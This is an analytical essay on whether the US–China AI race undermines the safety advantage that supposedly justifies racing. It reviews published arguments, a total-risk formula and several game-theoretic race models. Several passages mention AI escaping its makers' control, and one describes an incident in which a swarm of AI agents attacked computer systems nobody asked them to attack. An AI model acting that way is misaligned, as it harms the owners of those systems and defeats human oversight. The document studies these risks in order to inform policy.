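# Does Racing to Keep an AI Lead Erode the Safety Advantage That Justifies Racing?

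## The argument and how to test it

Companies in the United States and China are competing to build the most capable AI systems, and politicians in both countries treat leadership in AI as a national goal. People usually call this the AI race. Its participants anticipate artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would vastly exceed them. Many people working toward such systems also believe one could cause a catastrophe, for instance by escaping its makers' control or helping someone build a biological weapon.

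Some people argue that developers who take the danger of AI seriously should still hurry, because otherwise someone less careful will reach very powerful AI first. Racing means developing AI faster than one would if no rival were close, in order to get there first or stay ahead. A lead is how far one developer or country is ahead, measured in months of capability. The argument depends on the safety differential, which is the risk of catastrophe if the rival reaches very powerful AI first, minus the risk if the leader does. Critics answer that racing erodes the safety differential meant to justify it.

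### The case for racing

The simplest argument for racing is that someone will build very powerful AI and American developers would build it more safely than Chinese ones, so American developers should build it first.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a current version of the argument in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) mainly proposes that developers slow down, but it limits the slowdown to the size of the American lead. To explain the limit, Amodei argues that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing" (quoted in Bauschard, *The Race to What?*, 2026). Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its makers intend. He adds that even if the Chinese projects avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven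 drones. He says he agrees on this point with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who had called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026).

Amodei's passage combines a fear of accidents with a fear of domination. Domination by China would be just as bad if Chinese engineers were the most careful in the world. Haste could undermine the argument about accidents, however, because that argument depends on a difference in care. Anthropic opens a 2026 paper on two scenarios for 2028 with the political case, without mentioning care. It argues that democracies "must lead" because the leaders can shape the rules and norms that govern AI.

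The accident version also requires that the danger depend on who builds the AI. If the odds of disaster were the same for every developer, there would be no safety differential and no safety reason to care who arrived first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster. He argues, and this seems right as far as it goes, that whether a developer loses control of a model depends on how carefully it trains the model, how well it can see inside the model, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong.

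The argument leaves open how large the safety advantage is. Bauschard complains that the claim about China is "more asserted than demonstrated", and Amodei himself gives reason for caution about the American side. In the September essay he describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and he acknowledges similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic. American developers could still be safer than Chinese ones, but an American win would carry a risk that is well above zero and can increase.

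Other advocates race for reasons that have nothing to do with care. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct their view from four assumptions:

- It is technically feasible to build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
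- Some other country is racing, or is likely to.

A government could accept all four claims and race out of self-interest, even if its developers were no safer than its rival's. The safety case for racing therefore depends on the further assumption that its developers are safer. Mateusz, writing on the forum LessWrong for the research group Convergence Analysis, also distinguishes wanting to win from having reason to race. Someone could think that American dominance would be good, other things being equal, and still deny that racing for it is the best bet once China reacts. Mateusz notes that the debate usually concerns only the race itself and leaves the other claims in the background.

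### The reply, step by step

Critics can grant that American developers start out more careful. Their reply concerns what racing does to that care:

1. Staying ahead of a close rival requires speed.
2. Speed cuts safety effort (the time, staff and compute that a developer spends on testing, aligning and safeguarding a model) and oversight (checks by people outside the team that builds the model, such as auditors, regulators and courts).
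3. The leader's risk therefore rises toward the rival's, and the safety differential shrinks.
4. The differential was the reason for racing, so that reason weakens.

Parts of this argument are almost as old as talk of an AI race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and that even describing AI development as a race carried risks. An article in Foreign Affairs (2019) argued that the belief that a race is on could lead every country to deploy unsafe systems. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argued that rapid AGI development is already leading to corner-cutting.

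Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the fullest account of why faster development should reduce safety. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models, and to use it as a research tool, before a more capable one replaces it. They therefore make less safety progress by the time developers reach any given level of capability. Competition also shifts people and computing power toward making models more capable, which further reduces safety progress by cutting the work done each month.

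The halving holds only if all else is equal. A developer that doubled its safety staff and compute whenever it doubled its speed could make up some of the loss, though probably not all of it, because more staff and compute can't speed up every test.

Racing can also make the remaining safety work less valuable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer has a safety range, the level of capability it can handle safely, and a capability frontier, the level it has reached. Testing shows when the frontier is about to leave the safety range. The developer then needs to be able to stop, which Carlsmith calls capability restraint. A company that won't stop for fear of losing its lead gains little from learning that its next model is dangerous. It could therefore keep its whole testing budget during a race and still lose much of the protection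 that testing used to provide.

Racing also weakens oversight. Legislatures need time to deliberate, and AI progress can't speed that up much. Racing developers also have reasons to keep secrets from competitors, and the same secrecy keeps information from regulators and the public. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) argues that a secret military project would also hinder technical safety work by shutting out the open research and broad collaboration that hard safety problems require.

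Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the racing case's assumptions that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that the same assumptions imply the race is extremely dangerous. For one country to pull so far ahead of every other military and AI system, capabilities would probably have to improve extremely fast around the level of ASI. Existing control methods are most likely to fail when improvement is that fast, and there would be the least time to invent new ones. Losing control of a system that can overpower the world's armies would be among the worst possible accidents.

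Katzke and Futerman also dispute the common claim that a lead gives the front-runner a safety buffer, some spare months to work on safety before the rival catches up. They argue that if ASI is decisive, China has reason to sabotage or attack an American project before it finishes. They see only three cases in which China would not. China might not grasp what is at stake, but then it is not racing and the United States has no need to. The project might stay secret, but its size makes that unlikely. Or China might think it has a good enough chance of winning to leave the American project alone, but that means a close race, with nearly all resources going into capabilities and no buffer left. I find no error in the logic of the three cases, but they rest on a guess about Chinese decisions.

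A government behind in the AI race might judge even a limited strike on a nuclear-armed country too dangerous. In that case, the United States could keep the buffer its lead provides.

Advocates of speed have two further answers. The first is that slowing capabilities would slow safety as well, because alignment researchers need powerful systems to study and hope to use them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly agree but reply that many protections, such as an agreement between Washington and Beijing, do not come from machine learning. The second answer comes from the political scientist Sarah Kreps, in the same Perry World House collection as Brundage. She argues that the danger lies largely in the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments can misjudge each other, and that acceleration would shorten this period. Her argument concerns war between states more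 than laboratory accidents, so it could be correct even if haste makes the models less safe.

Katzke and Futerman, like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argue from incentives. This makes it plausible that a developer drops some testing when a rival closes in, but they don't measure how much.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Even if the critics are right that racing is dangerous, a government might answer that China will race anyway, so holding back would only let China win. Whether that argument holds depends on how each side ranks the possible outcomes.

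In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to build ASI is a trust dilemma, because even the winner would risk war, loss of control, and a concentration of power that could end its own democracy. A country confident that its rival was holding back would therefore not want to build ASI itself.

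The payoffs below are for one side, and higher is better.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the racing view | Trust dilemma, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Trust dilemma, Katzke and Futerman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| This side races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| This side holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

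Let p be the probability that the other side holds back. On Katzke and Futerman's numbers, holding back earns 10p on average and racing earns 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is the better choice once p exceeds one ninth. On Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers, the threshold is one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, no value of p is high enough. The exact thresholds mean little, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs matters. But they illustrate why Katzke and Futerman think imperfect verification of a treaty could suffice, because the worse a race looks compared with mutual restraint, the less certain each side needs to be that the other will hold back.

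Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn the prisoner's dilemma into the trust dilemma by changing three payoffs. They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the catastrophic risks. They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because a rival could steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres, so being first might not bring dominance. Then they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation would bring safety benefits of its own. The argument depends on this last change. Without it, racing alone and mutual restraint are tied at 3, and a country that races never does worse than one that holds back. Someone who doubts that the two governments would cooperate productively can therefore accept most of the paper and still favour racing.

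A government may also prefer to win alone. Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want to survive, a view known in international relations as defensive realism. Leaders who want dominance, or who think the chance of losing control is small, could prefer winning alone to mutual restraint, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman quote an earlier essay in which Amodei calls for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority", which is more than survival requires. Companies with profits at stake may push their governments the same way. So the trust dilemma describes how governments would see the situation if they shared Katzke and Futerman's estimate of the danger. Whether they do is an empirical question that the model cannot settle.

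One side's decision to race also affects the other's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race if its rival is certain to do so. They think no rival's choice is that certain, and that an American race would make a Chinese one more likely. Mateusz likewise warns that an American crash programme could bring about the Chinese programme it was meant to beat. Testing the argument therefore includes examining how Chinese developers actually behave.

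### Total risk as a formula

A little arithmetic helps to separate claims that the debate tends to run together. Let q be the chance that the leader arrives first, a the risk of catastrophe if it does, and b the risk if the rival does. Then:

total risk = q·a + (1 − q)·b

The safety differential is b − a. Racing is supposed to raise q, which moves probability from the more dangerous outcome to the safer one. Critics reply that racing also raises a. The numbers below are invented and are only meant to illustrate how the parts interact.

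| Scenario (invented numbers) | q | a | b | Differential (b − a) | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No racing | 0.6 | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 18% |
| Racing raises q and nothing else | 0.8 | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 14% |
| Racing also makes the leader slightly less safe | 0.8 | 12% | 30% | 18 points | 15.6% |
| Racing makes the leader much less safe | 0.8 | 15% | 30% | 15 points | 18% |
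| Both sides speed up and q does not move | 0.6 | 15% | 35% | 20 points | 23% |

Without racing, total risk is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30%, or 18%. In the strongest version of the case for racing, racing raises q to 0.8 and changes nothing else, so total risk falls to 14%. But if racing also raises a to 15%, total risk returns to 18%, even though the leader's risk is still half the rival's. Showing that American developers remain safer than Chinese ones is therefore not enough to show that racing helped.

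The general condition is easy to derive. Write q′ for the leader's chance of arriving first when it races, and Δa and Δb for the amounts by which racing raises the two risks. Racing lowers total risk only if

(q′ − q)·(b − a) > q′·Δa + (1 − q′)·Δb

where a and b on the left are the risks without racing. The left side is the benefit: the extra chance of arriving first, multiplied by the original differential. In the example it is 0.2 × 20 points, or 4 points. The right side is the cost. Because the leader now wins 80% of the time, each point of risk it adds to its own system costs 0.8 points overall, and five such points cancel the benefit. The likelier the leader is to win, the more its own carelessness matters.

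Total risk is greater if the rival speeds up too. The two sides' efforts may cancel out, so that q stays at 0.6 while a rises to 15% and b to 35%. Total risk is then 23%, the highest in the table. The differential is still 20 points, as it was before anyone raced, so a leader that looked only at the differential would see no reason to stop.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. Suppose the definition includes Chinese military domination, the other half of Amodei's fear, and b rises to 50%. Total risk without racing is then 26%, and the leader's own risk could double from 10% to 20% before racing stopped reducing total risk. This is why people who fear domination most can admit that haste makes American AI less safe and still want to race. Katzke and Futerman would answer that the broader definition also raises a, since an American ASI could give a few Americans unchecked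 power.

The formula also assumes that someone will build ASI. Katzke and Futerman give an example without that assumption. In it, the United States believes that building ASI carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20% risk that China builds it, which the United States considers equally disastrous. A state concerned with its survival would therefore build. But if the United States holds back, there is an 80% chance that nobody builds ASI, and an agreement that both sides trusted could raise that chance until holding back became the safer choice. A fuller formula would include a term for nobody building ASI and another for a war that breaks out before anyone builds it.

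Erosion of the differential, its disappearance and a rise in total risk are thus three separate claims. The differential can erode while total risk falls, as when a goes from 10% to 12% and racing still leaves everyone safer than before. Total risk can also rise without erosion, as when both sides speed up. And the differential can disappear because the Chinese developers become safer. If they adopted the Americans' methods and b fell to 10%, the safety case for racing would be gone, and total risk would be 10%. Evidence that American companies test less when a competitor is close is evidence about a. To show that the differential shrank, one also has to know what happened to b, and to show that total risk rose, one has to know how much the hurry changed q.

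## The "Racing to the Precipice" model: how the size of a lead affects safety

The formula for total risk includes the chance of catastrophe if the leader arrives first, but not what determines that chance. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) addresses this with a simple model of how much safety a rational team would give up to finish first. The paper began as a technical report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016, and several later models of AI races build on it. In the model, how careful the leader is depends on how far ahead it is and how much it would mind losing.

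### Teams, safety and enmity

Several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is how fast it could go if it took no precautions. Capabilities are random, with every value between 0 and a maximum, μ, equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Safety therefore slows every team at the same rate, and taking full precautions slows a team as much as losing one unit of capability.

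The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions don't affect the outcome, because only the winner builds an AI.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival succeeding. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of an enmity of 0.4, at which a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

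The teams in the model differ only in capability. They all have the same enmity toward each other and the same fear of disaster, so in the model American teams are not more careful by nature than Chinese ones.

### How much safety the leader keeps

Suppose that everyone knows everyone else's capability. Only the top two teams matter then. Call the gap between them Δ, and suppose the leader chooses safety level s. To overtake it, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. If it does, it wins and can expect a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)·s. Overtaking therefore pays only if

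s − Δ > (1 − e)·s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that won't tempt the second team to overtake it by being less careful. If its lead Δ is smaller than e, that level is s = Δ/e, and the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/e. If its lead is at least e, it chooses full safety.

The model measures the lead, Δ, relative to how far full safety precautions would set a team back. If they would delay a team by a year, a three-month lead is a Δ of 0.25. On that assumption, the chance of disaster is as follows.

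| Lead over the second team | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 month | 92% | 83% | 67% |
| 3 months | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 6 months | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 months | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The important pattern is that a leader one month ahead gives up most of its safety, while a leader one year ahead gives up none. These percentages should not be read as forecasts. They are so extreme partly because the model assumes that an AI built without precautions is certain to cause a disaster.

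*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that the second team keeps a safety level of (1 − e)·Δ/e, where e is enmity and Δ is the lead. At an enmity of 0.5 and a three-month lead, the leader keeps 50% of full safety and the second team keeps 25%. Until the leader reaches full safety, the difference between the two equals Δ. It is 25 points with a three-month lead, 8 points with a one-month lead, and zero when the teams are level. Since the teams have identical values, all of the leader's extra care comes from being ahead, and the rival would be the more careful team if the two swapped places.

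### Why both sides can cite the model

The lower rows of the table support the case for a lead. At an enmity of 1, extending a lead from three months to six cuts the chance of disaster from 75% to 50%. At an enmity of 0.5, the same extension cuts the chance to zero. If American developers have a large lead, the model gives a good reason to keep it.

Critics can point to the upper rows, where a narrow lead and strong enmity remove most of the leader's caution, even though it fears disaster as much as ever. They say this is happening between the United States and China.

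Enmity complicates the political case for racing. Someone who thinks Chinese domination would be about as bad as losing control of an AI has an enmity close to 1. That belief is the strongest reason to want to win, but it also leaves the leader with the least safety for any given lead. In the model, a longer lead makes the leader safer only if the lead grows by a larger percentage than enmity does. Suppose a government's campaign to stay ahead extends its lead from three months to four, but the hostility it causes raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.8. The leader's safety then falls from 50% to 42%.

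How a team gets its lead also matters. Capability is fixed in the model, so a team can go faster only by dropping precautions. The model therefore gives a reason to want a lead, but it doesn't show that rushing is a good way to get one. A team that gained capability through better researchers or chips could take more precautions, but one that skimped on them to stay ahead would already have given up the safety that the lead was supposed to provide.

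### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also averaged the chance of disaster over all the capabilities the teams might have, in three situations: no team knows any capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows all the teams' capabilities. Their formulas give these results for a few example settings.

| Setting | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
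| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. When every team knows every other team's capability, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67%, because the two best teams are likely to be closer in capability. Adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capabilities vary widely. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1%, because only weak teams take risks in that situation and a weak team is unlikely to be the best of five.

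How much time a company has to be careful depends on its lead over its nearest competitor, wherever that competitor is, so a national lead over China does not by itself give any American company that time. An American company that was a year ahead of every Chinese developer but a month ahead of another American company would have a one-month lead. It might mind losing to the American company less, which would weaken its incentive to cut corners on safety.

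A team that doesn't know where it stands has little reason to take risks, a result that surprised the researchers. If the team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each win is worth s·e more to it than a loss. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the added risk balance at a safety level of s = μ/(e·n). Two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2 therefore choose full safety.

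When teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take risks, but a weak team wins only if every other team is weak too, which is fairly rare. When everyone's capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, which happens more often than every team being weak. So learning that a rival is close can make the leader less careful. Public information is not always more dangerous than private information, as the last row of the table shows, but in this model total ignorance is never more dangerous than either.

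### When luck helps decide the winner

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide a close race. Emery-Xu and colleagues thought this unrealistic, because research involves luck. They added a number, m, for how decisive a small advantage is. One team's chance of beating another becomes

1 / (1 + exp(−m × difference in score))

A team with a score advantage of 0.1 has a 52% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 65% chance when m is 6. As m grows without limit, the chance approaches 100% and the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

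When luck matters a lot, both states choose full safety, because cutting corners gains them too little to justify the risk. Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, and it also determines whether openness helps. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main plotted example, where enmity is high, public information is safer when decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. The warning against too much information therefore applies mainly to the last stretch of a race, when everyone knows what remains to be done.

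The atomic bomb is their example of a race that became more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast the remaining work quite well. It spent heavily on the project and later went ahead with the first test although some of its physicists still worried about igniting the atmosphere. I find this suggestive at best, because the United States also entered the war in those years and would have hurried anyway.

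The race to build intercontinental missiles shows a different danger, which is that a country may wrongly believe it is behind. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was on its way to having hundreds of missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public information might have slowed this race.

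In a forum post summarising their work, Emery-Xu and colleagues noted that leading AI companies were publishing their results and still investing significantly in safety, contrary to what the 2013 model predicts for close competitors. They thought uncertainty about how to make progress could explain this. If so, the companies' restraint may not last, because the same model implies they would cut safety as the path to very powerful AI became clearer. The researchers also advised readers not to rely too heavily on any single model, including their own.

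Emery-Xu and colleagues also let states differ in how much they mind a disaster, and suggest that democracies mind more than autocracies. The American case for racing rests on a similar assumption. They find that a democracy acts less safely when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it responds to the autocracy's corner-cutting by cutting some corners itself. So even a leader that is more careful because of its values, and not just because it is ahead, becomes less careful when it competes with a careless rival.

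### When a laggard gambles

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a tie is the most dangerous position. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) show in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a moderate gap can be worse. Their model has two states, and each can reach three levels of knowledge about a new technology. At the top level, a state can use the technology without risk. Below that, it can wait and hope to learn more, or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. At the second level, it can also deploy a weaker version that is safer because the state understands it better. Deploying the more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike.

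A state at the first level has no safer version to fall back on. If it hates losing and its crude technology has a decent chance of working, it takes the risk of using it. At the second level, it could have the same chance of success with less risk, so the overall danger falls when the laggard catches up. If enmity is lower, or the laggard's technology is too poor to win, the laggard prefers to wait, and a tie is more dangerous. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) likewise found that human participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

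This complicates the advice to seek a lead. If China is far enough behind to give up, a longer American lead is safer for everyone. If China is behind but still in contention and sees American victory as a disaster, the lead may make it reckless. Stafford and colleagues don't recommend closing or widening gaps as a general policy. They think reducing enmity may work better, since higher enmity never lowers the risk in their model.

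The leader may also respond to a laggard that takes big risks by deploying sooner. This can be rational even if the leader cares only about safety, because it might win before the laggard causes a disaster. The model therefore supports part of the safety case for racing. But the leader adds its own risk by deploying a technology it doesn't yet understand.

### When safer technology leads to more risk

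Safety research can also change how states behave. In one of the numerical examples from Stafford and colleagues, enmity is 0.3 and the weaker, better-understood version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. What the states do depends on the risk of the most powerful version:

- Above about 20%, neither state deploys anything while one is ahead, and if they draw level they use only the weaker version.
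- Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits, but the leader no longer does.
- Below about 17%, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have.

Suppose researchers cut that risk from just above 20% to just below 17%. Each deployment of the most powerful version is now safer, but both states start deploying it, and the race becomes more likely to end in disaster. Economists call this risk compensation, and the usual example is a driver who goes faster because he is wearing a seatbelt. Further improvements reduce the overall risk, because the states are already being as reckless as they can be.

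I wouldn't conclude from this that safety research is usually harmful. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents an interactive version of a related model, treats a rise in risk as an unlikely edge case that requires restrictive assumptions. More often, competitors offset some or all of the benefit by building more powerful systems. That still weakens the argument that a leader can race and rely on better safety methods to keep the risk down, because competition also affects how much of the improvement the leader keeps as safety.

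### The assumptions that matter most

All of these results assume that safety work reduces a team's performance. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) calls this reduction the safety tax. In the 2013 model the tax is the same for every precaution, but in practice some safety work makes a product more reliable and might help a company compete, while other work, such as a long test before release, mostly takes time. If full safety took six months instead of twelve, a three-month lead at an enmity of 1 would let the leader keep 50% of full safety instead of 25%. If there were no safety tax, every team would choose full safety, even in a close race. The critics' argument is therefore strongest for precautions that cause delay and bring no commercial benefit.

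The models also assume one winner. If several developers could succeed and share the benefits, coming second would be less bad, which is equivalent to lower enmity. Bova and colleagues show how a windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to give away much of any enormous profit, could have this effect. Suppose enmity is 0.8, the winner pledges half of its prize, and the companies regard the donation as 40% as bad as a disaster. Under their formula, effective enmity falls to 0.5. A leader with a three-month lead then keeps 50% of full safety, up from 31%. And if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right to doubt that being first brings dominance, governments that believe in a single winner are giving up safety for dominance they would not gain.

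Losing teams may also cause disasters. When Emery-Xu and colleagues made the risk depend on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's, the race became more dangerous, because each state received less of the benefit of its own care. This also weakens the case for racing, since a careful American winner would not prevent an accident in a Chinese laboratory unless it could stop the Chinese project.

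Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster is worse than a rival's victory by at most the value of winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets disaster be far worse. In its model, a state either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, with no such risk. When the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas imply that two evenly matched states both race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. When that ratio is between 1.6 and about 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. Under the same assumptions, a frontrunner with an 88% chance of winning pauses once the ratio reaches about 1.4, even if its rival races, while the laggard keeps racing until the ratio reaches about 3.6. A clear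 lead can therefore make pausing rational for the leader at a much lower ratio than for the laggard.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In his winner-takes-all race, both sides suffer the same catastrophe whoever deploys, so its size doesn't affect the decision and even an enormous one deters nobody. The conclusions differ because a state that waits in Tan's model is just as exposed to its rival's mistakes and also loses the prize, while a state that pauses in Roussel and colleagues' model may still win, and then wins safely. Tan also finds that sharing the prize, or making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the harm, can restore caution.

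The 2013 model also simplifies by having each team choose its safety level only once. A real developer can hurry for a while and stop when the danger grows. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this by having the leader race to a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pause until safety or its rival catches up.

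## Models from 2026 in which companies choose how fast to go

In the 2013 model, a team's capability and precautions determine its speed. Real companies also choose their speed directly, by deciding how much computing power to put into building the next AI system. Economists published several models of that choice in 2026. The main ones leave China out, so they show how hard American companies would race if they competed only with each other.

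### Compute, capability and danger

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the AI industry during what he calls the takeoff period. It starts when an AI model can automate machine learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) between serving customers, making models more capable, and safety research. At full speed, it uses 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research, and the rest for customers. Compute doubles every six months whatever the companies do.

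Quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. Progress also speeds up as the AI models improve, because they help with the research. A company at full speed takes about 15 months to cross the first half of the capability scale and about 3 months to cross the second half, which holds three quarters of the danger.

Gan counts two kinds of danger. Running a model carries some risk every month, and training a stronger one adds more, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces both:

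danger per month = (danger from running current models + danger from new gains in capability) × e^(−S)

A year of safety research at the 5% level cuts the danger at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would have been.

A company that slows down therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it spends more months running models that could go wrong. In Gan's baseline, the gain in knowledge matters more. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, one extra month lowers it to about 73%. If time brought no safety knowledge, delay would only increase the risk. The baseline also assumes that researchers learn as much about safety in a month with weak models as with strong ones. People who think alignment research requires powerful systems would dispute that.

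### The prize and the shared risk

In Gan's model, three companies compete for a commercial prize worth three times what each company would otherwise be worth. A company that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

A catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys the value of all three. A company that speeds up counts only its own loss, a third of the total, and ignores its competitors' losses. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

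The prize and the externality together determine how much danger a month of delay must remove before a company will accept the delay:

required reduction = N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

Here N is the number of companies, r is the rate at which they discount the future (0.25% a month), κ is how strongly a month's head start improves a company's odds (7.5%), and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value (one half). With three companies, the required reduction is about 8.3% a month, and the prize accounts for 7.5 points of that. These percentages measure danger added up over time, so they are not quite points of probability. A single rule for all three companies would require a reduction of only 0.25%, because no company loses ground when all of them wait and the rule is based on everyone's losses.

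| Gan's baseline | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, but speed doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule for all three, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 6% rule would make the three companies best off together. They race anyway, although they know the danger and have no foreign rival. Gan leaves out what the public would lose in a catastrophe and what customers would gain from getting better AI sooner, so the best rule for society could be slower or faster.

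How much of the racing is attributed to the prize depends on which cause is removed first. If speed stopped helping to win the prize, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%, which closes about nine tenths of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if each company first had to count all the danger its own research adds, the risk would fall to 33% with the prize still in place, and removing the prize would then close only 39% of the gap. The two causes multiply each other because a company that counts only a third of the danger gives every private gain from speed three times as much weight relative to that danger.

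### Where the numbers come from

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took, along with the number of companies, from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). *How to pace the US frontier* gives the numbers "for the sake of example" and calls both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment highly uncertain. In the same example, strict outside risk assessment cuts the risk to 40%, and Gan used that figure to set how much safety research helps. He also assumed the 50% research share, then chose the value of κ that would lead companies to pick it.

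So the model shows how strong an incentive the prize would have to be for companies to race this fast, and how much they would slow down without it. It doesn't show that they would race this fast.

Gan also ran the model with a full-speed risk of 25%. The common rule then cuts the risk to about 4%, so the gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The share of the gap explained by the prize also falls, from 65% to 44%, averaged over the two ways of counting.

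If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no value of κ leads companies to choose the 50% share. This fits poorly with the surveys Gan cites, in which AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, although the surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff, and assuming one should raise the estimates. The model also fails to fit when the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. A short takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so a company that hurries through it avoids more exposure.

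Neither failure means the companies would stop racing. When the danger is very low, impatience and the hazard externality push them to put more than 50% of their compute into capability research, even without a prize. When the takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months and κ keeps its baseline value, they put in 95%, which is everything except the safety share.

A more serious weakness is that the companies in Gan's model ignore revenue from customers when they make decisions. A real company loses sales when it moves compute from customers to research, which gives it a reason to hold back. The companies in the model also choose one research share for the whole takeoff, so they can't slow down when the danger grows or when a competitor slows down.

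### Safety rules and restraint by one company

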